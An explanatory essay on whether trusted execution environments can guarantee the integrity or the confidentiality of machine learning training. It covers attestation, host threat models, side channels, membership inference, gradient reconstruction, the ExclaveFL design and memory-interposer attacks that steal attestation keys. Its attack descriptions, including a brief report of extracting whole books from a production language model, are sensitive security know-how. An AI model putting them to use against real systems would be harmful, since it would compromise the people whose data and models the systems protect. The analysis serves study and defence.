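# Why the integrity of machine learning is harder to guarantee than its confidentiality when training uses trusted execution environments

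## Model training, trusted execution environments and the two guarantees

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor in which code runs shielded from the operating system and from whoever runs the machine. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA build TEEs into their chips, and the large cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". A TEE is meant to guarantee both confidentiality, which means outsiders cannot read what is inside it, and integrity, which means they cannot alter it. Anyone who trains a machine learning model on somebody else's computer would like both, but researchers disagree about which is harder to guarantee. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) argue in their survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* that integrity is harder. Other researchers, looking at much the same hardware, conclude that it is easier.

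Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chest X-rays, each with a doctor's diagnosis, and wants to train a model that flags pneumonia. It has no machine large enough, so it rents one from a cloud company that it does not entirely trust.

### One training step and the lifecycle around it

The model is a function *f* with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. Given an X-ray *x* it produces a prediction *f*θ(*x*), and training is the search for values of θ that bring the predictions close to the doctors' labels *y*. The search proceeds in steps, and every step repeats the same operations:

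1. The training program fetches a batch, which is a small group of X-rays with their labels.
2. In the forward pass it runs the batch through the model's layers and gets predictions.
3. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between predictions and labels into a single number.
4. In the backward pass the program works from the last layer to the first and computes how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. These values together are the gradient.
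5. The optimizer, the rule for using the gradient, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the simplest version the update is θ ← θ − η ∇θ ℓ(*y*, *f*θ(*x*)), where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the shift. (Mo and colleagues print the rule without ℓ, which looks like a slip, since their own text has the training minimize the loss.)

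Each training step builds on the last, as a model with one parameter shows. Let the prediction be θ·*x*, with a single example *x* = 2, *y* = 6, squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. From θ = 1, the gradient is −16 and the update gives θ = 2.6. The next gradient is −3.2, and θ becomes 2.92, close to the right answer of 3. Suppose someone flips the sign of the parameter between the two steps, so that the second starts from −2.6. The program still computes that step correctly, but the gradient is now −44.8 and θ becomes 1.88. With more steps and no further interference, this model would move back towards 3. Whether a real network would also recover has to be tested by experiment, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

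Training is only the middle stage of a model's life. Mo and colleagues put data preparation before it: collecting and labelling the X-rays, removing bad records, sometimes adding slightly altered copies to enlarge the set, and holding some back for testing. After training, the model is released, and clinics start to feed it new X-rays and act on its predictions. Retraining then starts from the released parameters and updates them with newer data.

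Different parties may control each stage. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the owners of the data, the model and the computing platform, whose interests often conflict. In the example, the hospital owns both the data and the model, and the cloud company owns the platform. If a software firm supplies the training program and wants to keep it secret, there are three parties with reasons to distrust one another.

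### How the hardware isolates a computation

On an ordinary cloud machine, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical computer among many customers, giving each one a virtual machine. The cloud company controls the hypervisor and can read everything in the customers' memory. Encrypting the X-rays on disk and on the network does not prevent this, because the training program has to decrypt them before it can use them.

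A TEE uses the processor to close that gap. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains how in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The processor reads data from main memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs to the running workload. It computes on the plain data inside the TEE, where other software cannot reach it, and encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. Because the keys stay in hardware, an administrator who dumps the machine's memory gets ciphertext.

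A chip can keep memory secret without protecting it against changes, though. An attacker who cannot read an encrypted block might still overwrite it or replace it with an older copy of itself (a replay). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the hardware in Intel's current design for virtual machines detects replay, corruption and remapping of memory.

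TEEs differ in how much software they protect. An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, protects one process. The programmer splits the application into a trusted part that runs in the enclave and an untrusted part that talks to the operating system. This leaves little code to review but makes a large training program hard to port. A confidential virtual machine, as in AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, protects a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, and existing software runs in it unmodified. In October 2025 ANSSI still described enclaves as more popular in commercial deployments, but said most future development would likely go to virtual machines. By May 2026, *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing*, from the industry association the Confidential Computing Consortium, called confidential virtual machines the most common form.

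Large training runs also need graphics processors (GPUs), which for years sat outside the protected boundary. NVIDIA's Hopper generation was the first GPU family with a TEE, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The GPU's TEE works only with a TEE on the main processor, and the two exchange encrypted data through a shared staging area. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Hopper's H100 chip does not encrypt the GPU's own memory or the direct NVLink connections between several H100s; the successor generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. NVIDIA presents its newest platform, Rubin, as the first TEE to span a whole rack.

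Outsiders have limited means to check any of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the GPU design, found that most of the relevant components are either sealed inside the chip or available only as compiled programs. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection on Blackwell but assumed that the protection works.

### Attestation, and what a valid report covers

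Isolation doesn't help the hospital if the hospital cannot tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one. Attestation addresses this by producing a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code the machine loaded into the TEE. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) describes a typical exchange, which in the hospital's case would go like this.

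The hospital sends the rented machine a challenge, which is a fresh, unpredictable value. The machine passes it to a trusted component in the processor, which gathers evidence including a hash of the loaded code (a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code does), the processor model, the firmware version and whether the protected mode is on. The component signs the evidence and the challenge together, using a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The hospital checks the signature, confirms that the report is new by finding its own challenge in it, and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the job uses a GPU, there is a second report to check. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain has passed.

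The hospital sends the key that decrypts the X-rays only at this point. The order matters because the program image is readable before launch, as ANSSI points out, so the cloud company could read any key stored in it. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a nearly identical case in which a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state. In the RFC's terms, the rented machine is the attester, whoever appraises its evidence is the verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the relying party. Here the hospital is both the verifier and the relying party.

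The measurements behind a successful check mainly describe the state at launch, and the Confidential Computing Consortium states in its 2026 paper that attestation will not detect a successful exploit after that point. Even the state at launch can be only partly measured. In a common arrangement, the hash covers the virtual machine's image but not the applications that run inside it, so many machines doing different work return identical measurements. The hospital would then know that its Linux image had started on a genuine processor, but nothing about the training script. ANSSI adds that a host can supply more memory pages after startup, which no report reflects.

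The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of software verifies the next before starting it. On the cloud services ANSSI reviewed, customers could not check the full chain for a confidential virtual machine, partly because the provider supplies the firmware that runs first.

Some designs attest to more than the launch state. *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes a system whose signed reports can include data from the running job. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026) is a draft on attestation that continues during operation, and tests of its countermeasures on a reference implementation are still to come. But measuring the code, however accurately or often, doesn't show that the code is correct. If the training program has a bug, attestation certifies the buggy program. The hospital has to establish by other means whether the parameters at step 40,000 are right.

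### The assumed attacker

In the standard threat model for TEEs, the host is untrusted. Mo and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the machine's operating system, hypervisor and ordinary applications, and who may be the service provider itself. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao use the milder term "potentially misbehaving host". They explain that the host need not be malicious, but it is a large body of software that a customer is better off not having to trust.

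Such a host can still do harm even when the isolation works perfectly. It carries all data between the virtual machine and the disks and network cards, so it can read, change or delay whatever the customer has not protected separately. It can send malformed input to trigger a bug, or well-formed input with a harmful value. Reshetova and Bilbao give the examples of a false time of day and bad randomness for the random number generator. The host can also use timing as an attack, because it has some control over when events reach the protected machine.

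How the attacker behaves matters as much as what it controls. An honest-but-curious attacker runs the job exactly as agreed and tries to learn secrets from what it can see. An active attacker changes data, code, messages or timing. A cloud administrator who wants to look at a celebrity's X-ray is honest-but-curious, while a competitor who has bribed that administrator to ruin the model needs an active attack.

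Threat models for TEEs almost always exclude denial of service, because whoever owns the machine can switch it off. They differ on physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis includes basic ones, such as pulling out chilled memory chips or listening on the wires between components, but excludes those that need long or invasive access, such as scraping the chip open. ANSSI reads the vendors' security targets as excluding all physical attacks. The manufacturer and its supply chain are treated as trusted, and the customer is responsible for flaws in its own code inside the TEE.

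The sources differ most in how they treat side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing or power use, that reveal secrets. The consortium describes a cryptographic routine that does one operation for a 0 in the secret key and two for a 1, so anyone who measures the chip's power draw can work out the key. Mo and colleagues leave side channels outside their threat model, while Reshetova and Bilbao count them as part of the attack surface. The consortium makes chip vendors and software developers jointly responsible for them, so in practice the hospital's programmers are responsible for part of the work.

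The consortium lists integrity, rollback and replay attacks among those that one vendor may protect against and another may not, so a buyer has to check what a particular chip covers. ANSSI considers confidential computing insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, partly because researchers have regularly broken these protections for ten years, in some cases extracting the keys that sign attestation reports. It advises users worried about such an administrator to choose a provider they trust or run their own hardware.

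### Three ways for the hospital's run to go wrong

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment in which outsiders cannot view data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. For training, it helps to regroup these three properties and add something that the hardware definition leaves out.

Confidentiality means the attacker learns nothing about the protected data or model beyond what the owner intends to release. Suppose the hospital orders a confidential virtual machine but skips attestation. The cloud company's administrator secretly starts the job on an ordinary machine, the program decrypts the X-rays, and the administrator copies them out of memory. Training still runs correctly and produces the model the hospital asked for, so the hospital has no reason to suspect anything, and no later repair can undo the disclosure.

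Execution integrity means that the output is what the declared program produces from the inputs it received. To save time, the hospital might keep its program in an enclave and send the heavy matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU outside it. Mo and colleagues describe designs that mask the numbers first, so that the GPU works on data that look random. The X-rays stay confidential because the administrator cannot recover them from the masked numbers, but the administrator can still change one of the products that the GPU returns. The enclave then removes the mask, computes a wrong gradient from the altered number and updates the parameters with it, so every later training step starts from wrong parameters.

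Lifecycle integrity extends execution integrity to the data that enter training and to the model or results that leave it. Suppose that a week before the upload, someone with access to the hospital's archive changes the label on 300 pneumonia cases to "healthy". The hospital then encrypts the files, attests the machine, releases the key and trains the model. The TEE performs every operation correctly on the labels it received, so execution integrity holds by definition and the attestation report is valid in every field, but the model has learned to miss some pneumonias. The consortium writes that a TEE lets users trust the results of a computation. For this run, that is true only in the sense that the arithmetic is right, and a radiologist still could not rely on the model's diagnoses.

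The same guarantee can fail when the finished model leaves the TEE. If the model file is unsigned, the administrator can replace it with another, and the clinics that download it have no way to notice. A signature made inside the TEE would let them check that they have the file the training program produced, but it would do nothing about the 300 labels.

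## The argument that integrity is the harder guarantee

The TEE worked correctly but did not stop the hospital's 300 changed labels. Mo and colleagues see such cases as part of a general imbalance, in which TEEs have limits in protecting confidentiality and "even more severe" limits in protecting integrity. Their short argument runs several points together, and the strongest version their text supports has five premises.

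1. An attacker on confidentiality wants particular information, such as one patient's X-ray or the values of the parameters. What the model retains about that patient may also shrink as training mixes in more data from other people.
2. An attacker on integrity has a much wider choice of goals. Ruining the model counts, and so does making it slightly worse or wrong only on certain inputs. The attacker can strike at any stage, from the labelling of the data to the delivery of predictions.
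3. One change can be enough, even a change to a single training step or to one bit of a gradient or weight.
4. The owner cannot put the whole lifecycle inside the TEE, so some stage always stays open to change.
5. Nobody can tell a wrong weight from a right one by looking at it. No theory predicts what value a given weight should have after training, so the only sure test is to rerun the training with the same settings and compare.

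Premises 2 to 5 show that integrity is hard to guarantee. The attacker needs to do very little (premises 2 and 3) and still has somewhere to do it (premise 4), and the hospital will not notice (premise 5). Premise 1 adds the comparison with confidentiality, which the argument needs to show that integrity is harder to guarantee.

| | Attacker on confidentiality | Attacker on integrity |
|---|---|---|
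| Goal | A particular secret | Any change to the model or its results |
| Access needed | Sight of memory, gradients, the finished model or its predictions | The power to alter a label, a gradient, the timing of threads or the delivered model |
| Number of chances | Each time the secret, or something computed from it, passes where the attacker can see it | Every training step, plus data preparation and delivery |
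| Visible traces | Usually none, since reading alters nothing | A changed value, which looks like any other value |
| What counts as success | Learning the secret, or guessing it better than chance | Strictly, any wrong output; in practice, a model that misbehaves enough to matter |

The survey gives little support for Premise 3. Mo and colleagues give two examples of a single changed step: Byzantine attacks, in which a participant in distributed training sends false values, and attacks that tamper with thread scheduling. Neither example is a single flipped bit. They also write that one error merged into a shared model can make it unusable or stop it from converging, but they give no figure for how often this happens.

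The premise is also ambiguous. If it refers to execution integrity, one altered bit in the output breaks the guarantee by definition. But confidentiality should then be defined just as strictly, so that it fails if an attacker learns one bit about one patient. If only damage that matters to the hospital counts, a flipped bit is enough only when it spoils the diagnoses, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does. The survey applies the strict standard to integrity and the loose one to confidentiality, which explains some of the gap it finds.

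### Every step, or only the secret parts

A better reason to expect integrity to be harder to guarantee than confidentiality is that each training step builds on the last, so execution integrity requires every step to be right. Suppose the hospital's run takes 100,000 steps and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an unnoticed error. The chance that the whole run is right is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 90%. If the chance of an error at each step is one in 100,000, it drops to about 37%. An attacker doesn't depend on chance and needs only one unguarded step, so the hospital has to shield or check every step.

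Confidentiality does not always require protecting the whole computation. The hospital can shield only the parts that carry the secret. Mo and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that keeping a network's first layers inside the TEE protects the original inputs, while keeping the last layers inside protects information about which records were used in training. The remaining layers can run outside on an ordinary GPU, which is called partitioned execution. Partitioned execution alone does not protect integrity, because the administrator can still alter whatever runs outside the TEE.

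Like integrity, confidentiality can be broken by a single failure, since one observation that reveals the secret to an attacker is enough. But an owner can often design a system so that fewer observations reveal the secret, whereas no design can remove a training step's dependence on the step before it.

Even this advantage requires the owner to know exactly which secret needs protection. Mo and colleagues warn that protection built for one type of privacy can fail when the goal changes. A hospital that shielded only the first layers might keep its X-rays hidden but still reveal whose they were. If it wants to hide everything, it has to shield more, and the advantage over integrity shrinks.

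### When both attackers are active

The survey describes the confidentiality attacker as honest-but-curious and the integrity attacker as active. This makes the comparison uneven, because an attacker who may only observe has fewer options than one who may also interfere. Nothing in the survey's threat model justifies the difference. Mo and colleagues state that the untrusted host can attack either guarantee. A cloud administrator willing to corrupt a gradient would presumably also be willing to manipulate the machine to steal an X-ray.

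The survey also makes confidentiality look easier to guarantee by excluding side channels, which mostly threaten confidentiality. Duy and colleagues, who reviewed more than 140 works on TEEs and machine learning, made these attacks a central topic and set aside adversarial attacks on integrity. Mo and colleagues also discuss several side-channel attacks, despite the exclusion. In one, from the Privado project, an attacker watched which memory locations an enclave used while a model classified encrypted images. From that pattern alone, the attacker could infer an image's class with 97% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 71% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. That attack was on predictions, not training, but it shows how much an enclave can leak even when nobody reads its memory. Another attack, Hermes, recovered a model's exact weights from the traffic between the main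 processor and the GPU, which GPU TEEs now encrypt.

An active attacker needs only one success to break confidentiality, just as with integrity. Someone who obtains the key to the hospital's files can read all 100,000 X-rays. Some flaws threaten both guarantees. Mo and colleagues cite security reviews of Intel's TDX, which found weaknesses that might leak information or give an attacker more privileges. An attacker with enough privileges can both read and write data.

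Part of the comparison still holds, because the integrity attacker has more goals to choose from. A competitor who wants the model to fail can settle for almost any damage. The larger difference is in data preparation. Encryption keeps the X-rays secret on their way from the archive to the TEE, whatever they show, but nothing equivalent guarantees that the data is correct. A signature proves that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, but if the label was already wrong, the signature covers the wrong label. Mo and colleagues make this point about supervised learning, where people usually assign the labels by hand and no signature controls what they write.

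Once training has finished, however, integrity is easier to guarantee than confidentiality. The clinics can check a signature from inside the TEE to confirm that they received the right file. Confidentiality has no such simple fix, because the hospital deliberately releases the model, which contains information about the X-rays.

### Membership inference, and why hidden parameters do little against it

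In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Mo and colleagues rank this as the mildest of the attacks on private data, but it can still do harm. If the hospital had trained its model only on patients from its HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's record was in the training data would reveal the patient's HIV diagnosis.

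The attack works because a model tends to do better on examples it trained on than on new ones. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, worked out the best possible version under certain assumptions. They treat training as partly random and assume that it ends at parameters θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ℓ(θ, *z*ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the training records *z*ᵢ, ℓ is the loss, and *T* sets how random the training is. Parameters with a low total loss are therefore the most likely outcome. The attacker then compares two hypotheses, one in which the record *z* was in the training set and one in which it was not. The losses of all the other records appear under both hypotheses and cancel out. If half of the candidate records are members, what remains is

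P(*z* is a member) = σ((τ(*z*) − ℓ(θ, *z*)) / *T*), with σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here τ(*z*) is roughly the loss that a typical model would have on *z* without having trained on it. (The full formula also averages over what the attacker does not know about the other records.) Suppose *T* = 1 and typical models have a loss of 2.0 on an X-ray. If the hospital's model has a loss of 0.1, the probability of membership is σ(1.9), or about 87%. If its loss is also 2.0, the probability is 50% and the attacker has learned nothing. The attacker needs the comparison with τ because any decent model would have a low loss on an easy X-ray, even without having trained on it.

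The parameters enter this formula only through the loss. An attacker who can submit an X-ray and see the probability the model assigns to the correct label can calculate that loss. Seeing the parameters too (white-box access) therefore adds nothing to seeing the outputs alone (black-box access). Mo and colleagues cite this result when they say that hiding parameters in a TEE does little against membership inference.

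Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) dispute this result in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*. They argue that its assumption about θ fits a special kind of training, with carefully chosen noise and steps that shrink towards zero, but not the stochastic gradient descent that people normally use. Their derivation for ordinary training contains extra terms that depend on the gradient and curvature of the loss, and an attacker needs the parameters to compute them.

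They turned these terms into an attack and tested it on small models. The usual measure of such an attack is the AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen member of the training data above a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. On a dataset of shopping records, the new attack reached 0.703. LiRA, a leading black-box attack that trains many reference models to learn how losses differ between members and non-members, reached 0.644. With the threshold set so that 1% of non-members were wrongly flagged as members, the new attack found 13.7% of the members and LiRA found 4.7%. On a handwritten-digit task, however, LiRA did slightly better.

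Suri and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker knows every other record in the training set, and that the attack performs much worse without that knowledge. They present it as a tool for auditors. The extra knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, since a black-box attack with the same knowledge reached 0.737 on a smaller version of the shopping data, against 0.791 for theirs. So hiding the parameters probably gives some protection, at least for small models facing an unusually well-informed attacker. Researchers still disagree about how the two kinds of attack compare in general. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones, while *LeakBoost* (2026) says white-box attacks typically have stronger signals.

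### Data reconstruction

In data reconstruction, the attacker has to recover a record without having a candidate to test. Gradients can make this easy. For example, a model might predict θ·*x* + *b*, with θ = 1, *b* = 0 and squared error as the loss. If it trains on the single example *x* = 2, *y* = 6, the gradient is −16 for θ and −8 for *b*. Dividing the first by the second gives the input, 2. This always works for such a model, because the gradient for θ is *x* times the gradient for *b*. If a network's first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds a constant, the same division returns the whole X-ray, provided the batch contains only one. Larger batches mix several X-rays together and need more elaborate attacks.

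Hiding parameters works better against reconstruction than against membership inference. A TEE that keeps the parameters, gradients and intermediate values inside prevents an attacker from getting the numbers needed for the division used in reconstruction. Membership inference can work with only the predictions, which the clinics must receive for the model to be useful.

Models that generate text are an exception, because they can reveal their training data even when their parameters are hidden. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the near-verbatim extraction of two whole books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose parameters are not public. For most books, the method recovered at least part of the first chapter, but after that the output often diverged from the original.

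### Does later training dilute the secret?

Premise 1 includes the suggestion that information about any one record fades as training goes on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) provide a good test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text and attacked them with LiRA. When the models made a single pass through an amount of text suited to their size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model. Records seen early in training were also less exposed than later ones, as the premise predicts.

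But the protection weakened when training repeated the same text. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. A hospital with only 100,000 X-rays would probably train on them many times, so it can take little reassurance from the single-pass results.

The model's size and the record itself also matter. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. On one of its measures, the extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.21% in the smallest model to 20.91% in the largest, while all three had barely memorized *Orlando*.

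One kind of leakage also doesn't predict another. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members of the training data, and 713 of them were. Even the most easily extracted of those would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. A model can therefore leak the fact that a record was in its training data while leaking almost none of the record's contents.

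Dilution also protects less than premise 1 suggests, because it applies only to traces left in the model. An administrator who reads an X-ray from unprotected memory gets all of it, whether at step 1 or step 100,000. And if later training can dilute a record's effect on the model, it might also dilute the effect of a bad update, just as the one-parameter model would move back towards the right answer after somebody flipped its sign. The survey says that later training helps confidentiality but does not address whether it also helps integrity.

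The main remedy for leakage through the released model is differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that no single record has much influence on the result. A number ε measures how much influence remains. Sablayrolles and colleagues show that ε-differential privacy limits an attacker's gain in confidence about whether a record was in the training data to ε/4. With ε = 0.01, an attacker who started at 50% could get no further than 50.25%. Differential privacy usually reduces the model's accuracy. Duy and colleagues treat this kind of protection as a separate requirement when different parties own the data and the model, because even if a TEE isolates training perfectly, the resulting model can still reveal information about the patients in its training data.

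### The questions left to experiment

The argument that integrity is the harder guarantee depends partly on empirical facts. Premise 4 depends on how much of a training run now fits inside a TEE and how much slower it runs there. It also matters whether the owner can detect a change made in the stages that stay outside, especially labelling, or at least limit the damage.

Premise 3 needs evidence on how often one wrong bit spoils a finished model. The rate may be very different for random faults than for changes an attacker has chosen carefully. If most random errors fade during later training, the hospital can tolerate many of them, but it could still be vulnerable to a competitor who knows which update to corrupt.

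Premise 5 may overstate the cost of checking. A full rerun would double the hospital's bill, but the hospital could repeat a small sample of steps instead. Whether that is enough depends on how often the sample would catch cheating and whether the hospital could repair a model after discovering the tampering late.

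## The argument that integrity is the easier guarantee for trusted hardware

The case for integrity as the easier guarantee begins with side channels, which let an attacker read data but not change it. The Privado attack revealed the classes of encrypted images but could not have changed how they were classified. Two newer side channels also write nothing into protected memory. AMD's notice *TDXRay* describes outside research on a tool that traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. Another AMD notice describes PowerHooK, which recovers parts of encryption keys from the power consumption of chips running AMD's SEV technology.

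These leaks will probably continue. AMD treats TDXRay's techniques as known behaviour outside the SEV-SNP threat model and advises programmers to write code that resists them, for instance code whose running time doesn't depend on any secret. That is practical for a short cryptographic routine but much harder for a whole training program and its libraries. A designer who expects more leaks could stop relying on secrecy and ask what the hardware can still guarantee without it.

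### Enclaves that the host can see into

Tramer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Sealed-Glass Proofs*, modeled this question formally. They assume that other programs on the same machine can see all of an enclave's secrets and internal state. The host still cannot tamper with the enclave, and the hardware attests that it ran a particular piece of code correctly. Later papers call this a transparent enclave.

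Such an enclave can still protect a secret if its owner also owns the machine. Tramer and colleagues built a marketplace for software flaws on this principle. A researcher who has found a flaw wants payment before revealing it, and the buyer wants proof before paying. The researcher checks the flaw in an enclave on her own computer and sends the buyer only the attested result. Anything the enclave leaks goes to the researcher, who already knows it. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, handles the payment so that neither side can cheat.

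When the hospital rents a machine, however, the host belongs to the cloud company. With a transparent enclave, the company could read every X-ray but could not alter a training step. The hospital would still get a correctly trained model, but its patients would lose their privacy.

Federated learning brings the hospital closer to the researcher's position. Several data owners each train on their own machines and send only model updates to a central server, which averages them and sends back a new model for the next round. Each hospital's X-rays stay on hardware it controls, so a leak from its own enclave does not give them to an outsider. The updates can still reveal something about the X-rays, and the hospitals have to trust the server to average correctly.

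*Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (Zheng, Lai and colleagues, 2022) handles these problems with separate tools. It keeps the updates secret with masks that cancel out when the server adds the masked updates. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 4. Each pair shares a secret number, which is 20 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. The first hospital in each pair adds the number to its update and the second subtracts it, so A sends 32, B sends −6 and C sends −14. The total is 12, as it would be without masks, but the server never sees the individual updates.

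An enclave on the server then proves that the addition was correct. Zheng and colleagues assume that this enclave is transparent and rely on the hardware only for secure attestation and signing. If the enclave leaks, the attacker sees masked numbers. In their tests on image datasets, protecting the server's work this way added almost nothing to its running time.

### How ExclaveFL records a training run

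Adding up updates is a small part of training. *ExclaveFL*, due for presentation at the ACM Symposium on Cloud Computing in November 2026, extends the idea to all the computations that produce a federated model. It assumes that any participant might cheat. A hospital might skip removing personal information or train on fewer records to save money, and the server might leave one hospital's updates out of the average. It also assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the network, and can read protected memory through side channels. The system is designed to make every deviation from the training procedure visible afterwards, rather than to prevent it.

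The computations run in what the paper calls exclaves, execution environments that guarantee only integrity. The host may read everything inside an exclave, but only the exclave's own code can change its data. The only secret left is the key that signs attestation reports. A separate security processor on the chip holds this key, and software can never access it. Code in an exclave can only send that processor data to sign.

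After each operation, such as a round of local training, the exclave asks the security processor to sign a record with three parts:

(hashes of the inputs, hash of the code, hashes of the outputs).

This record ties a particular model update to the program and data that produced it, whereas an ordinary attestation report would show that the right training program had started.

The dataset needs extra protection because it sits on a disk outside the exclave. Each hospital prepares its disk with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes in which the top hash changes if any block of data changes. The exclave checks each block against the tree when reading it. The top hash, combined with a random value, goes into the record. An auditor can then confirm, without seeing any X-rays, that the hospital used the same ones in every round.

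The auditor combines the records into a graph. Two records *x* and *y* are linked if an output of *x* is an input of *y*, that is, if in(*y*) ∩ out(*x*) ≠ ∅. Suppose the hospitals have agreed to add noise to their updates for differential privacy. In one round, hospital A's training exclave receives the global model and produces an update with hash *u*. Another exclave takes *u*, adds the noise and produces *n*. The server's exclave then averages *n* with the other hospitals' noisy updates.

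If someone changes A's noisy update on its way to the server, the hash in the server's record matches no output, so the link is missing. If A skips the noise and sends *u* directly, every hash matches, but the graph has no noise record where the auditor expects one. If the server leaves out hospital B, B's last record has no link to a later one. If A alters its X-rays between rounds, the top hash of its dataset changes. If anyone edits the code, its new hash isn't on the auditor's list of approved programs.

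Nobody has to trust the service that stores the records, since changing one invalidates its signature and withholding one leaves a gap. The scheme also works with any number of dishonest participants, whereas many statistical methods for filtering out harmful updates need an honest majority.

Each record proves only that the operation took place at least once. A hospital could presumably run the noise step several times, submit the version it liked best and discard the other records, and the graph would look normal. The system also does not try to detect data poisoned before training began.

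### The prototype and its cost

The researchers could not build a true exclave because AMD's firmware is proprietary. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD chip currently protects its messages to the security processor with secret keys stored in its own memory. An attacker who read those keys might be able to send requests for signatures as if they came from the virtual machine. The proposed firmware change would replace the keys with a page of memory that only the exclave and the security processor can access.

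The prototype substitutes a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip. It runs at a higher privilege level than the training code but on the same main processor. Its signing key is therefore in TEE memory, and the software shares caches with programs the attacker controls. An attacker might extract the key through a side channel, so the prototype still has some of the weakness that the full design would remove.

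In every test with four participants, the system reduced training throughput by less than 12% compared with an unprotected run. Throughput fell by just under 10% for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and about 4% of that came from using confidential virtual machines at all. It fell by 11% for LeNet, a small image classifier. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, hashing a gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds, and reading from the protected disk was 62% slower than from an ordinary one. These delays had little effect because the training itself took most of the time.

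Auditing added even less overhead. The researchers generated artificial records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, and a small virtual machine checked all the signatures and built the graph in 19 seconds. But GPT-2 was the largest model they trained, and the time spent on coordination and moving the model grew with its size. The tests don't show whether the loss would stay below 12% for a model with billions of parameters.

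### The secrets that integrity still needs

ExclaveFL keeps one secret, the key that signs attestation reports, because attestation cannot work without it. A signature proves only that the signer had the key, so an attacker who obtains it can sign a report for any program on any machine, including one without a TEE. With the key, the cloud company's administrator could train the hospital's model on an ordinary computer, change anything about the training, and send a validly signed report that names the right program.

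This makes the location of the key important. Intel's SGX uses a special enclave to create its attestation reports, so the attestation key is in TEE memory. *ExclaveFL* criticizes sealed-glass proofs for this reason. Tramer and colleagues assume that everything in the application's enclave can leak, but they still need the attestation key to stay secret. On SGX hardware, that key is in a neighbouring enclave open to the same kind of attack. AMD keeps its root signing key in the security processor, which fits the exclave design better.

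Protecting the root key does not guarantee integrity if the system also uses session keys. The hospital would normally check one attestation report, which certifies a session key inside the TEE, and then accept anything sent over that connection without asking for a new hardware signature on each message. The session key has to be in ordinary TEE memory because the software uses it constantly. An attacker who reads it through a side channel can send invented model updates that the other participants will accept as the TEE's. In ExclaveFL, the hardware signs each result separately, so a stolen session key does not help an attacker forge a result.

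GPUs make this harder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the software in the confidential virtual machine and an H100 GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Some of these keys encrypt data sent to or from the GPU, and others authenticate commands. The virtual machine needs its own copies of the keys, so an attacker who could read its memory and change the traffic to the GPU might be able to forge commands that the GPU accepts. This looks like a gap in ExclaveFL's argument, because its threat model lets the attacker read TEE memory, but its GPT-2 experiments depend on a GPU link whose integrity requires keys in that memory to stay secret.

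### Attacks that begin by reading memory

In 2025, researchers showed that stealing attestation keys was a practical risk. Two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used a device placed between the processor and its memory chips. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both targeted SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the WireTap team then extended its method to the newer DDR5.

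Their device only observes the memory traffic. That is enough to reveal data because the encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the data is the same, and can gradually work out what it is. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the threat model for TEEs already assumes.

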